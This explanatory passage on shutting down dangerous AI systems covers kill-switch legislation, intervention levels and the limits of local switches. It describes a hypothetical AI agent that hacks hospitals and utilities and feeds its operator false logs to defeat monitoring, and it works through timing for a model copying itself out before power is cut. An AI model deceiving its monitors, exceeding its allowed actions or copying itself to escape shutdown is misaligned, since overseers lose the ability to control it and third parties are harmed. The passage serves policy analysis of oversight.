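An adversary might cause several of these failures itself. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized company that runs an AI agent for commercial cyber operations on rented servers. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It also gives the company false logs so that the company's monitoring shows nothing unusual, much as the replayed readings misled the operators at Natanz.

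The law adds a further delay. According to Colgan and colleagues, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly if the company did not act voluntarily. They see the courts as the realistic route, and a court order takes time. An emergency button that works in under a second makes little difference if officials must wait for that order before using it. The paper covers only US law, and its scenario assumes a moderately dangerous system, because officials might disregard legal obstacles in a catastrophe.

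The 2026 proposals mostly concern who should order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would require developers of advanced AI to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, and would let the Homeland Security secretary order them to do so. It was still in committee in mid-September. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave the decision to the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials to advance a kill switch for frontier models and check regularly that it works. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals do not address how to carry out a shutdown.

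Feldgoise and colleagues distinguish levels of intervention, from chips and data centres to networks and software, and point out that each has its own "intervention owner", who may not be the AI's developer. At each level, a switch can be narrow or broad, from one chip to a whole data centre. Officials would need to know where an incident comes from, which switch would stop it with the least disruption, and how to contact that switch's owner. Preparing this information in advance would save more time than installing a faster breaker.

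### Copies on other machines

A local switch stops only the machines it feeds. Stan reports that large models run in data centres around the world, that companies build these centres to avoid single points of failure, and that a model's developer may not control all of them. Running a model also takes far less computing than training it, so the sites that could host a copy are smaller, more numerous and harder to find than the sites that could have trained it. Vermeer calls acting on a global scale "almost impossible", though he thinks local measures would have been enough for the incidents seen so far.

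Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to systems that cannot quickly restart elsewhere. For a system that has no other copy yet, the condition for a shutdown to succeed is roughly

time to detect + time to decide + time to cut the power < time to copy itself elsewhere

If a model's files take up one terabyte and the data centre's outgoing connection carries 10 gigabits a second, copying the files out would take about 13 minutes. Detection took 12 minutes in the September incident, so even with an instant power cut, people would have about a minute to decide. If separate equipment outside the AI system's control limited the connection to 10 megabits a second, copying would take more than nine days. That would give people time to use the switch, but neither the limit nor the switch affects a copy already running somewhere else.
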